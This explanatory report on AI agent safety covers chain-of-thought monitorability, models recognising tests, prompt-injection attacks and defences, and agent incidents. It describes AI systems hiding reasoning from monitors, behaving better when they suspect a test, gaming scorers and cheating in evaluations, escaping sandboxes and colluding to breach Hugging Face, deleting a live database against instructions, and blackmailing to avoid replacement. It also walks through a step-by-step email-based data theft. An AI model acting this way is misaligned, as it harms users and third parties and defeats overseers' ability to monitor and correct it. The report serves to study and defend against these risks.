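**Training on the reasoning text.** If developers penalise a model for writing about cheating, it may learn to stop writing about it rather than to stop cheating. Google measured this in a small training run that wasn't part of any product. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, signs of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) rose by 26% in relative terms, while words related to hacking fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from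 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning text, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate.

That comparison makes it likely that pressure on the text caused the silence. It also suggests that developers could prevent the silence by hiding the reasoning from whatever assigns the reward, though this won't necessarily be enough. OpenAI says it put no direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, yet Astra still became less monitorable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better text prediction and some architectural changes to a stronger ability to reason without writing the steps down. It also reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. If so, some of the loss of monitorability comes from the same methods that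 make models more capable.

**Reasoning in nonstandard language.** Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, has read many chains of thought from OpenAI's models. 凤凰网 reports that he saw words such as "illusions", "vantage" and "marinade" become far more common during training than they are in normal English. He estimates that they kept roughly their usual meaning about a third of the time. Nothing in training requires the reasoning to be standard English, so shorthand can develop, as it does in private notes, and a reader who sees it can't be sure what it means.

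A more drastic change would be latent reasoning, in which the model carries its intermediate results forward as numbers without turning them into words. The experts in UK AISI's May study disagreed about whether such designs will replace today's. Astra uses a small amount of a related technique, recurrent depth, which runs information through some of the layers more than once. This raises *L* in the earlier formula, so the model can take more steps before it has to write. OpenAI believes the effect on monitorability has been minimal so far.

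**Reasoning that outsiders can't see.** Some harnesses, including Codex and the one that helped Astra on ARC-AGI-3, carry material between calls in a form that outsiders can't read. The developer can still monitor it, but a company that rents the agent must rely on the plan, the actions and whatever summary the developer provides. Even if the model's reasoning is perfectly legible to the developer, that may not make the agent any easier for the company to check.

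Agents can produce more text than people can read. In 2026, Anthropic searched its records for cybersecurity tests in which Claude models had reached real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth. A broader search covered roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed.

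At one minute each, reading just the 9.2 million would take a person about 153,000 hours, or 77 years of full-time work. Reading all 481 million would take about 4,000 years. In practice, people can read only the few plans that a program selects. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier model to monitor another as typical. Readable text still helps a person check why the monitor raised an alarm, but it helps much less with cases the monitor doesn't flag.

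### When a model suspects a test

Much of what people know about agents' behaviour comes from tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In 96% of cases in one UK AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to 凤凰网, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

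Other measurements give lower figures because they count different things. Anthropic had investigators examine Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its own behavioural audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts, the investigators judged that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. For an earlier model, Mythos Preview, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the model privately considered that it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts. These figures should not be read as a rise from 29% to 96%.

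The danger is that good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which suspicion keeps the model on its best behaviour, and let *m* be how often it misbehaves otherwise. The test then shows a misbehaviour rate of

(1 − *a*) × *m*

Suppose *m* is 10%. If *a* were 96%, the test would show only 0.4%, and a dangerous model would look almost safe. If *a* were 43%, the test would show 5.7%. The first case is surely too pessimistic for Mythos 5.2, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, or believe it and behave no differently. Researchers have to measure both how often a model suspects a test and how much that suspicion changes the results.

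Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview by suppressing the internal activity associated with test awareness. In *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, akulakov describes the effect as small but consistent: the model cooperated with misuse somewhat more often and was slightly more deceptive. For Mythos 5.2, cheema found little or no estimate of the effect's size in Anthropic's published results. That omission is serious because Mythos 5.2 is the model that shows the most test awareness.

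The uncertainty already affects how people interpret progress. Claude models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in tests based on the July incident, but either better training or greater awareness of being tested would produce the same scores. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explains the improvement.

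More realistic tests should help, and UK AISI has built software that imitates the conditions of real deployment. But evaluators usually check whether a model suspected a test by reading its written reasoning, and this check becomes less reliable the more the model can think without writing. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internal activity to look for suspicion that never appears in the text.

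Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat it as important evidence of misalignment, even though a developer might say that the model knew nobody was real and was only playing along. Mythos 5 also reasoned that people were simulated when it was attacking real people in July.

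## What new dangers does access to tools bring?

An agent's bad tool call takes effect as soon as the harness runs it, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does no damage unless a person acts on it. Some mistakes are easy to undo, such as a bad edit in a project that keeps old versions of its files. But nobody can unsend a confidential email, and a bank transfer or the deletion of a file without a backup may be permanent. People can read a record of the agent's reasoning to learn why the loss happened, but that doesn't reverse it.

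Tools also expose the agent to people other than its user. An agent with a browser and an inbox reads text from anyone who can publish a web page or send it an email, and some of those people may want to control it.

### One stream of text

The harness joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of tool calls into one sequence of tokens, so when a tool call returns a stranger's email, the stranger's text becomes part of the prompt.

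The harness marks where each message begins and whether it came from the developer, the user or a tool. But these marks are tokens too, and the model has only learned from training to give some messages more authority than others, so nothing in the computation guarantees that it will. The model also can't ignore every instruction that arrives through a tool, because many are legitimate. For example, a project's README file may explain how to run the tests, and the user wants the agent to follow it.

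Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). In SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's text directly into a database command, and the visitor types something that the database runs as a further command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Current language models don't have separate channels for commands and other text.

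Willison also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into producing something its developer has forbidden. He thinks developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection, since a rude or dangerous answer from a jailbroken model mostly embarrasses the company that made the model. But prompt injection usually harms the user.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

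Suppose an agent can read its owner's email, open her private files and send messages. She asks it to summarise the morning's mail. One message is from a stranger and includes a line telling any AI assistant to find a certain file and send it to an outside address. If the attack works, the run goes like this:

1. The harness fetches the mail and adds it to the context.
2. The model treats the stranger's line as part of its job and writes a call to open the file.
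3. The harness opens the file and adds its contents to the context.
4. The model writes a call to send the contents to the stranger.
5. The model writes an ordinary summary of the mail, and the owner notices nothing.

Every tool worked as its developer intended, and the stranger didn't need a password. According to Willison, this kind of theft requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft.

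| What the owner removes | What the agent can still do | Why the theft fails |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Read strangers' messages and reply to them | It has nothing secret to send |
| Untrusted content | Work with private files and send messages | The stranger's instruction never reaches the model |
| A way to send data out | Read strangers' messages and open private files | The file's contents can't reach the stranger |

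Removing a part is harder than it looks. An inbox supplies two of the three parts, because it holds private messages and accepts text from anyone. Data can also leave by many routes besides email. A web request can carry stolen text in its address, and so can an image the agent loads or a link it gives the user to click. Splitting the work between sessions doesn't help if one session reads a stranger's message and saves a note that a later session, with access to the files, will follow.

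Users can also assemble the combination by accident. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to models, lets them mix tools from different suppliers. Willison describes one tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that had all three parts by itself. It could read public reports that anyone could file, read private projects, and publish proposed changes to code. He lists more than a dozen earlier products with similar weaknesses, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack. Their makers fixed nearly all of these weaknesses quickly, usually by blocking the way data could leave rather than by teaching the model to recognise the attack.

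The condition covers only data theft. An agent that cannot send anything out could still follow a planted instruction to delete the owner's files.

### How often do attacks succeed?

Greshake and colleagues described this indirect form of the attack in 2023. They showed, for example, that text on a web page could take over Microsoft's Bing Chat when the chatbot read the page. Their demonstrations didn't establish how often such attacks would work.

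AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024, made the problem measurable. It has 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace messaging, and 629 security tests, each of which combines a task with an attacker's goal. It records whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it carries out the attacker's goal. Both measures are needed because an agent that refused to read any email would be secure but couldn't do the user's work. Attacks succeeded against the best agents of the time in fewer than 25% of cases, and a separate attack detector cut this to 8%.

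Newer tests use attackers that adapt. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Gray Swan collected 85 realistic runs of coding and personal agents and chose a point in each where an outsider could plausibly have planted text. An attacker model called Shade then writes the planted text, and the model under test continues the run from there. The attack succeeds if the model takes the action the attack was meant to cause. Shade was trained against Claude models, so it may be less effective against other models and make them look safer than they are.

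The results for recent models vary enormously with the setting:

| Test | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Browser agent, no added safeguards | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% of attempts |
| Browser agent, with safeguards | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% of attempts |
| OpenAI's automated attacks | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% of attempts |
| Gray Swan's collected attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% within 15 attempts |
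| Gray Swan's collected attacks | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| Agents controlling physical equipment | GPT-6 generation, five configurations | 82–91% of cases |

The browser figures come from Anthropic's own report on the model, as cited by VentureBeat, and OpenAI published the Astra and Sol figures. Astra's 0.21% is the most encouraging number in the table, but OpenAI measured it using the same family of automated attackers that it uses to train its models. Gray Swan's attacks came from outside, and at least one of 15 succeeded far more often.

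*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) reports the figures for physical equipment. The agents obeyed instructions planted in emails, suppliers' updates and the output of device drivers, even when the instructions conflicted with what the agents could observe. They never refused a task or asked for confirmation. Astra is among the models in that row, so a model that is very hard to hijack in a familiar setting can still be easy to hijack in an unfamiliar one.

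Newer models aren't reliably safer than older ones. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several families of models, attacks compromised the agent in 19.6% of runs on average. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4, and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. The small model may have done well because a weak agent sometimes fails at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

### When the attacker can try again

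An attacker can keep sending emails until one works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% (Opus 4.8 with safeguards) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.21% (Astra, OpenAI's attacks) | 2% | 19% | 88% |

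The chance that an agent fails at least once grows with the number of attacks, just as it grows with the number of steps in a long task. An attacker needs only one failure, so the agent has to resist every attack to protect the user.

Real attempts aren't independent, which can make the table too pessimistic. VentureBeat reports that when testers repeatedly attacked Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a graphical screen without safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The formula predicts a 79% success rate after eight attempts, but it took 200 to reach 78.6%. Retrying evidently helped less than predicted because some situations were much harder to attack than others. With safeguards, the success rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards.

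The table may also be too optimistic, because an attacker who sees why one email failed can write a better one. An attacker who doesn't care which victim falls for the message doesn't need to retry. If a million people's agents read the same planted message and 0.21% obey it, the attacker has hijacked 2,100 agents. *AgentCanary* (2026), which tests agents in working software environments, similarly argues that moderate success rates add up as agents do more on their own.

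### Defences and what they cost

Developers can train a model to resist prompt injections. OpenAI built an attacker model, GPT-Red, and used the injections it wrote to train GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI has continued this approach with Astra. Some of the improvement seems to carry over to other attacks, which matters because a model could learn only to recognise one attacker's style. In another OpenAI test, an agent doing a browsing task could reach a message board full of improper instructions, such as requests for private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

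Training a model to distrust instructions in documents requires no effort from the user at each step, but the model may also ignore useful instructions. The training also only makes attacks less likely to succeed. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that neither such training nor warnings in the prompt can guarantee security, and that attackers can adapt to both.

A filter is a separate program, often another model, that checks text for attacks before the agent reads it or acts on it. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is a failing grade. The first row of the table shows why, assuming the agent follows every attack that gets through. Filters are more useful as one layer among several. If a filter misses 5% of attacks and the model follows 10% of those it sees, only 0.5% succeed, provided that attacks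 that get past the filter are no more likely than others to work on the model.

Filters also raise false alarms. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an attack and the filter wrongly flags 1% of innocent emails. It will then flag about 100 innocent emails for every attack. A user who has to review all of them will soon stop looking carefully.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, takes a different approach. It assumes that a model reading untrusted text may obey it, and builds the harness so that this does little damage. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes its parts. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the latest invoice from her builder and forward it to her accountant:

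1. A planning model sees only her request. It writes a short program that searches the inbox for the builder's email, picks out the invoice, looks up the accountant's address in her contacts and sends the invoice there.
2. A second, quarantined model reads the builder's email when the program needs something from it. This model has no tools. It can return a value, such as the name of the attached invoice, but it can't add a step to the program.
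3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a set of rules and allows or blocks the call.

If the builder's email contains a planted instruction to forward her bank statements too, the planning model never receives it and the quarantined model can't carry it out. The attacker could still try to corrupt a value, for example by supplying a false address if the program takes the recipient's address from an email instead of from her contacts. Separating the two models wouldn't stop this, but the labels would show that the address came from untrusted text and that its owner has no permission to read the invoice, so the interpreter would block the message.

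CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that it is much more secure than three simpler defences: limiting the agent to the tools a task needs, marking untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, CaMeL lowered the share of AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed from 84% to 77%.

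The loss is probably larger for open-ended work. CaMeL's planner has to write its program before the email is read, so it suits "forward the invoice" much better than "deal with whatever the builder wants", where the next step is meant to depend on the untrusted text. Someone also has to write the rules, and strict rules will block some messages that the user wanted to send. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code, which should help with the planning problem more than with the rules.

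CaMeL also can't ensure that the data is true. If the builder's email gives a false total, the quarantined model may copy it into a summary. The agent's owner may then pay the wrong amount, even though the agent took no forbidden action.

### Harm without an attacker

An agent can do the same kinds of damage by mistake, and its permissions determine how much. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

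The deletion happened partly because the agent disobeyed Lemkin and partly because a tool for writing code also had the power to erase the live application's data. Lemkin's instruction made deletion less likely, but an account that could only read the live database would have made it impossible. Replit later separated its customers' test databases from their live ones.

The principle of least privilege in security engineering is that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. This matters more for agents than for ordinary software, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might try. NeuralTrust, which sells security software for agents, gives the example of GPT-5.6 deleting a virtual machine that the user hadn't named. Limiting which machines an agent's account can reach prevents the agent from deleting any others, whatever makes it go beyond its instructions.

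OpenAI measured accidental harm by giving models tasks in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Each task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a policy on when the model should ask the user for approval. The table shows how often each unintended outcome occurred.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
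|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke failures, so the rates in everyday use should be lower. The improvement from Sol to Astra is large, but the policy barely changed how often Astra leaked data. This may be because a model requests approval only when it detects that an action is sensitive. An agent that confuses two similar files can attach the wrong one without detecting a reason to request approval.

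### What personal agents change

Personal agents combine these risks in one product. OpenAI's Dots work across email, text messages and the workplace chat program Slack, often without waiting for a request. Meta's Muse can connect to a user's email, home and car, and can write its own connections to other services. CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* says that more access can make such an agent more capable. But more access also tends to meet all three parts of Willison's condition, since an agent that handles someone's correspondence has to read private mail, accept messages from strangers and send replies.

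An agent with access to an inbox can often get into the owner's other accounts, because many websites let people reset a password by email. In Willison's example, an attacker plants an instruction to forward the password-reset messages and then delete them. To steal money, an attacker needs only an agent that reads untrusted content and can make payments, so hiding the owner's private files wouldn't prevent the theft.

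A personal agent also reads messages as they arrive, when its owner may be asleep. To test Dots in this situation, OpenAI sent them 50,000 simulated emails, 500 in each of 100 runs. Of these, 16,600 were attacks meant to make the agent reveal information, forward mail or divert payments, and none succeeded. In another test, the attacker repeatedly revised a single email after seeing the agent's responses. None of its 2,638 attempts succeeded either.

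These are good results, but they can't show that the true rate is zero. If an attack fails *n* times in a row and the attempts are independent, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible success rate at about 3/*n*, which is 0.11% for the second test. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have about a two in three chance of succeeding at least once. Both tests also used a version of GPT-Red, the attacker OpenAI trains its models against. Human testers found some weaknesses in how Dots handled sensitive information and asked for approval. OpenAI changed its policies in response, and says the remaining attacks are hard to reproduce and usually depend on elaborate preparation or very permissive instructions from the user.

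An agent that does many jobs for one person over time can mix them up. OpenAI gave Dots a series of related tasks with different limits on what they could do or share, and didn't always announce when the limits changed. Moderate breaches, such as carrying information from one job into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. A personal agent might do ten jobs in a morning. OpenAI saw no severe breaches.

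Meta designed Muse on the assumption that attacks will sometimes work. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes a virtual computer for each user, divided into two areas. The agent works in one, where it handles untrusted text and never receives the user's real passwords. Security software runs in the other, and everything the agent sends out must pass through a checkpoint that it can't override. So even a hijacked agent has no real passwords to leak, and the checkpoint can stop some of what it tries to send. Meta also offers up to $130,000 to anyone who reports a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

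Eleven weeks after the launch, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* that researchers had found a chain of flaws in Muse. Through these flaws, a single malicious web page could expose a user's private chats.

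## What happens when an agent pursues its task too far?

An agent can also bypass a limit when nobody is attacking it, because the limit keeps it from finishing its task. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a hacking test got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, and it didn't improve their scores.

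### Why obstacles favour shortcuts

Suppose an agent has to solve a programming problem, and a rule forbids it to look up the solution. If an honest attempt works, the run ends with the rule unbroken. If the attempt fails, the failure goes into the context and the model proposes something else. After fifty failures, the agent has used up its obvious honest ideas, and more of the remaining ones involve breaking the rule. A bigger budget gives it more chances to break the rule.

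This can happen even if the agent rarely cheats. Suppose it takes a shortcut on a small fraction *c* of its attempts. Shortcuts work with probability *w*, and honest attempts with probability *h*. The share of its successes that come from shortcuts is

*cw* / (*cw* + (1 − *c*)*h*)

The table uses *c* = 1% and *w* = 50%.

| Chance that an honest attempt works | Share of successes that come from shortcuts |
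|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 83% |
| 0 | 100% |

The agent's habits are the same in every row, and only the difficulty of the task changes. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, so very hard or broken training tasks can teach it to take shortcuts more often.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software during training. It got hold of the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the July incident, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools as training went on.

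An agent that stopped when it got stuck would avoid most of these problems, but persistence also makes agents useful on long tasks. A scoring rule that gives no credit for stopping also doesn't teach the model when to stop.

### Misreading, score-seeking and goals of its own

People often say that an agent "went rogue", which could mean several different things.

| Fault | What the agent is trying to do | What should stop it |
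|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Follow its instructions as it understands them | Telling it clearly what is off limits |
| Score-seeking | Pass the test by any route that works | Removing the reward for shortcuts and rewarding it for stopping |
| A goal of its own | Achieve something nobody asked for, such as avoiding replacement | Training that changes the goal, since clearer instructions may not help |

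The last column suggests an experiment in which researchers take the record of a run, change one thing in it, and let the model continue from there. If adding a sentence about what is off limits stops the bad behaviour, the model had probably misread its task. The categories can overlap, though, because an agent trying to pass a test may misread the rules in a way that helps it pass.

### The Hugging Face incident

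The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a specified weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products. The sandboxes were supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Agents running an internal research model, comparable in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the damage, though agents running Sol also took part.

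Some of the tasks were impossible by accident, because agents couldn't get the flag by using the specified weakness. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one, which is strong evidence that being stuck drove the behaviour.

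The agents had found a way to leave messages for one another and set up a shared board. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the records at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

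The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report said that whenever an agent issued a destructive command to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

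METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts said that they were looking for the test's answers. Some had searched for solutions online, but within hours of setting up the board, the agents could work out the flag for any task. However, they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version didn't include that check, so they could have passed with the flags alone.

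Working as a group changed what some agents were trying to do, even though this behavior looks like score-seeking. Some stopped working on their own tasks and instead collected access and information for the others. A few ran experiments that risked their own scores. OpenAI describes one agent that paused after reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if it had permission. Prompt injection exploits the same weakness, which is that an agent can accept an instruction from a source with no authority to give it.

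Other agents read the board, judged the project unethical and refused to take part. One objected to a plan to email the owner of a dataset, and some took destructive actions to stop a transfer of private data. The models' training against causing harm evidently had some effect, but not enough to stop the group.

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before the attack.

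| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident, and its repairs erase the board |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its height |
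| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken into its systems |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes the June alert. Responders traced it to agents using a message board, but OpenAI says the people in charge of the July response didn't know about the board. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. It didn't yet know that its own agents were the attackers.

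OpenAI has since locked away the research model, isolated its sandboxes more strictly and restricted internet access. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for a time, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

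Changing the scoring addresses the agents' motive most directly. OpenAI is expanding its use of scoring rules that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the notation above, an agent can then succeed by stopping, without taking a shortcut, even when *h* is zero.

### A convenient misunderstanding

The Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to search its cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude models had reached real systems. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mostly attributed these cases to the models misreading their situation. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and saw no sign of a model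 pursuing a goal of its own.

Claude Opus 4.7 fits that account fairly well. It was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. The model realised the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. When Anthropic later reran parts of the record with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

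Claude Mythos 5 fits it badly. The model published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic reported three findings that changed its interpretation:

- Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the tool results one at a time without the rest of the run, were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system.
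- Making it clearer that the environment was real led the model to acknowledge more possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- In several places, the model had noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated.

Anthropic now says it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed. It describes the behaviour as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. On this view, the model's misreading came partly from its drive to finish the task, so clearer instructions would only partly fix it. Anthropic still found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide anything.

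Having no way to stop may also contribute. In another of the incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Mythos 5 behaved similarly in the UK AISI test mentioned earlier. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the test's scope, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as it usually did at the time, so a configuration error can't explain those runs.

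### Real forms on real websites

All these incidents occurred in tests where people had asked a model to hack something. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder behaviour, some of it during everyday work inside the company. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier hacking incidents.

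In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carrying them out. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model filled in its form as someone who might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it only in October, when Anthropic told them.

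Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The false tip looks different, because nothing was blocking the model. Its task was to use web pages, which can include filling in forms, and it apparently didn't take into account that a real detective might read the answer. A test website or a rule against submitting forms would prevent this, but training an agent to stop at obstacles wouldn't. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

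### How common is cheating?

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* gives a more systematic picture of how often agents break rules than the incidents that reach the news. It defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is out of scope or that the rules forbid, whether or not the model means to deceive anyone. A language model reviewed the records of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests and flagged every cheating attempt it found. The reviewer can miss some, so the resulting rates are minimums.

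Every model sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't part of the exercise, and probed the testing software to see if it leaked the answer. Some considered in writing whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

The most extreme case again involved a task that was accidentally impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

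UK AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how often it cheats. It concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, shape this behaviour more than ability alone does. That is fairly encouraging, since developers can change how they train a model. But a more capable model could do more harm each time it cheats, or hide the cheating better, so the danger could grow even if the rate stays the same.

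Cheating also undermines the measurements people use to judge agents. UK AISI reads transcripts by hand to keep undetected cheating out of its published scores, and says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Would an agent act on a goal of its own?

In the incidents so far, agents pursued the task or its score by unacceptable means. Anthropic's 2025 study looked for a worse problem, agentic misalignment. Its follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, defines this as a model pursuing its own motivation against a user's instructions.

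The 2025 study behind the blackmail results mentioned earlier tested 16 models. In its best-known scenario, the model manages email at a fictional company and has a harmless business goal. It reads emails revealing that an executive plans to replace it later that day and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80%. The Jerusalem Post reports that the behaviour was most likely when a model faced replacement or a conflict between its goals, and that models frequently disobeyed explicit instructions.

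Critics call the scenario contrived. It puts a secret and a threat side by side and leaves the model few other ways to protect its goal. The researchers acknowledged that they had restricted the options on purpose. The 96% rate is therefore very weak evidence of how often an office agent would blackmail anyone, but it does show that training hadn't eliminated the behaviour.

The artificial setting may also have made the models look better than they were. In one version, Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed in about 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded it was being tested. This is only a correlation, because the experiment didn't control which conclusion the model reached, but it is evidence against the idea that models blackmail just to play along with a story.

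The same criticism applies to newer experiments. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes one in which Claude kept raising the alarm about a failed safety test after a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to stop. The Bureau notes that researchers build such scenarios deliberately, which raises questions about companies' incentives and what the results can prove. The lead researcher replied that the findings still expose serious gaps in control and accountability. Many people would approve of what Claude did, which makes the case hard to classify under any simple definition of misalignment.

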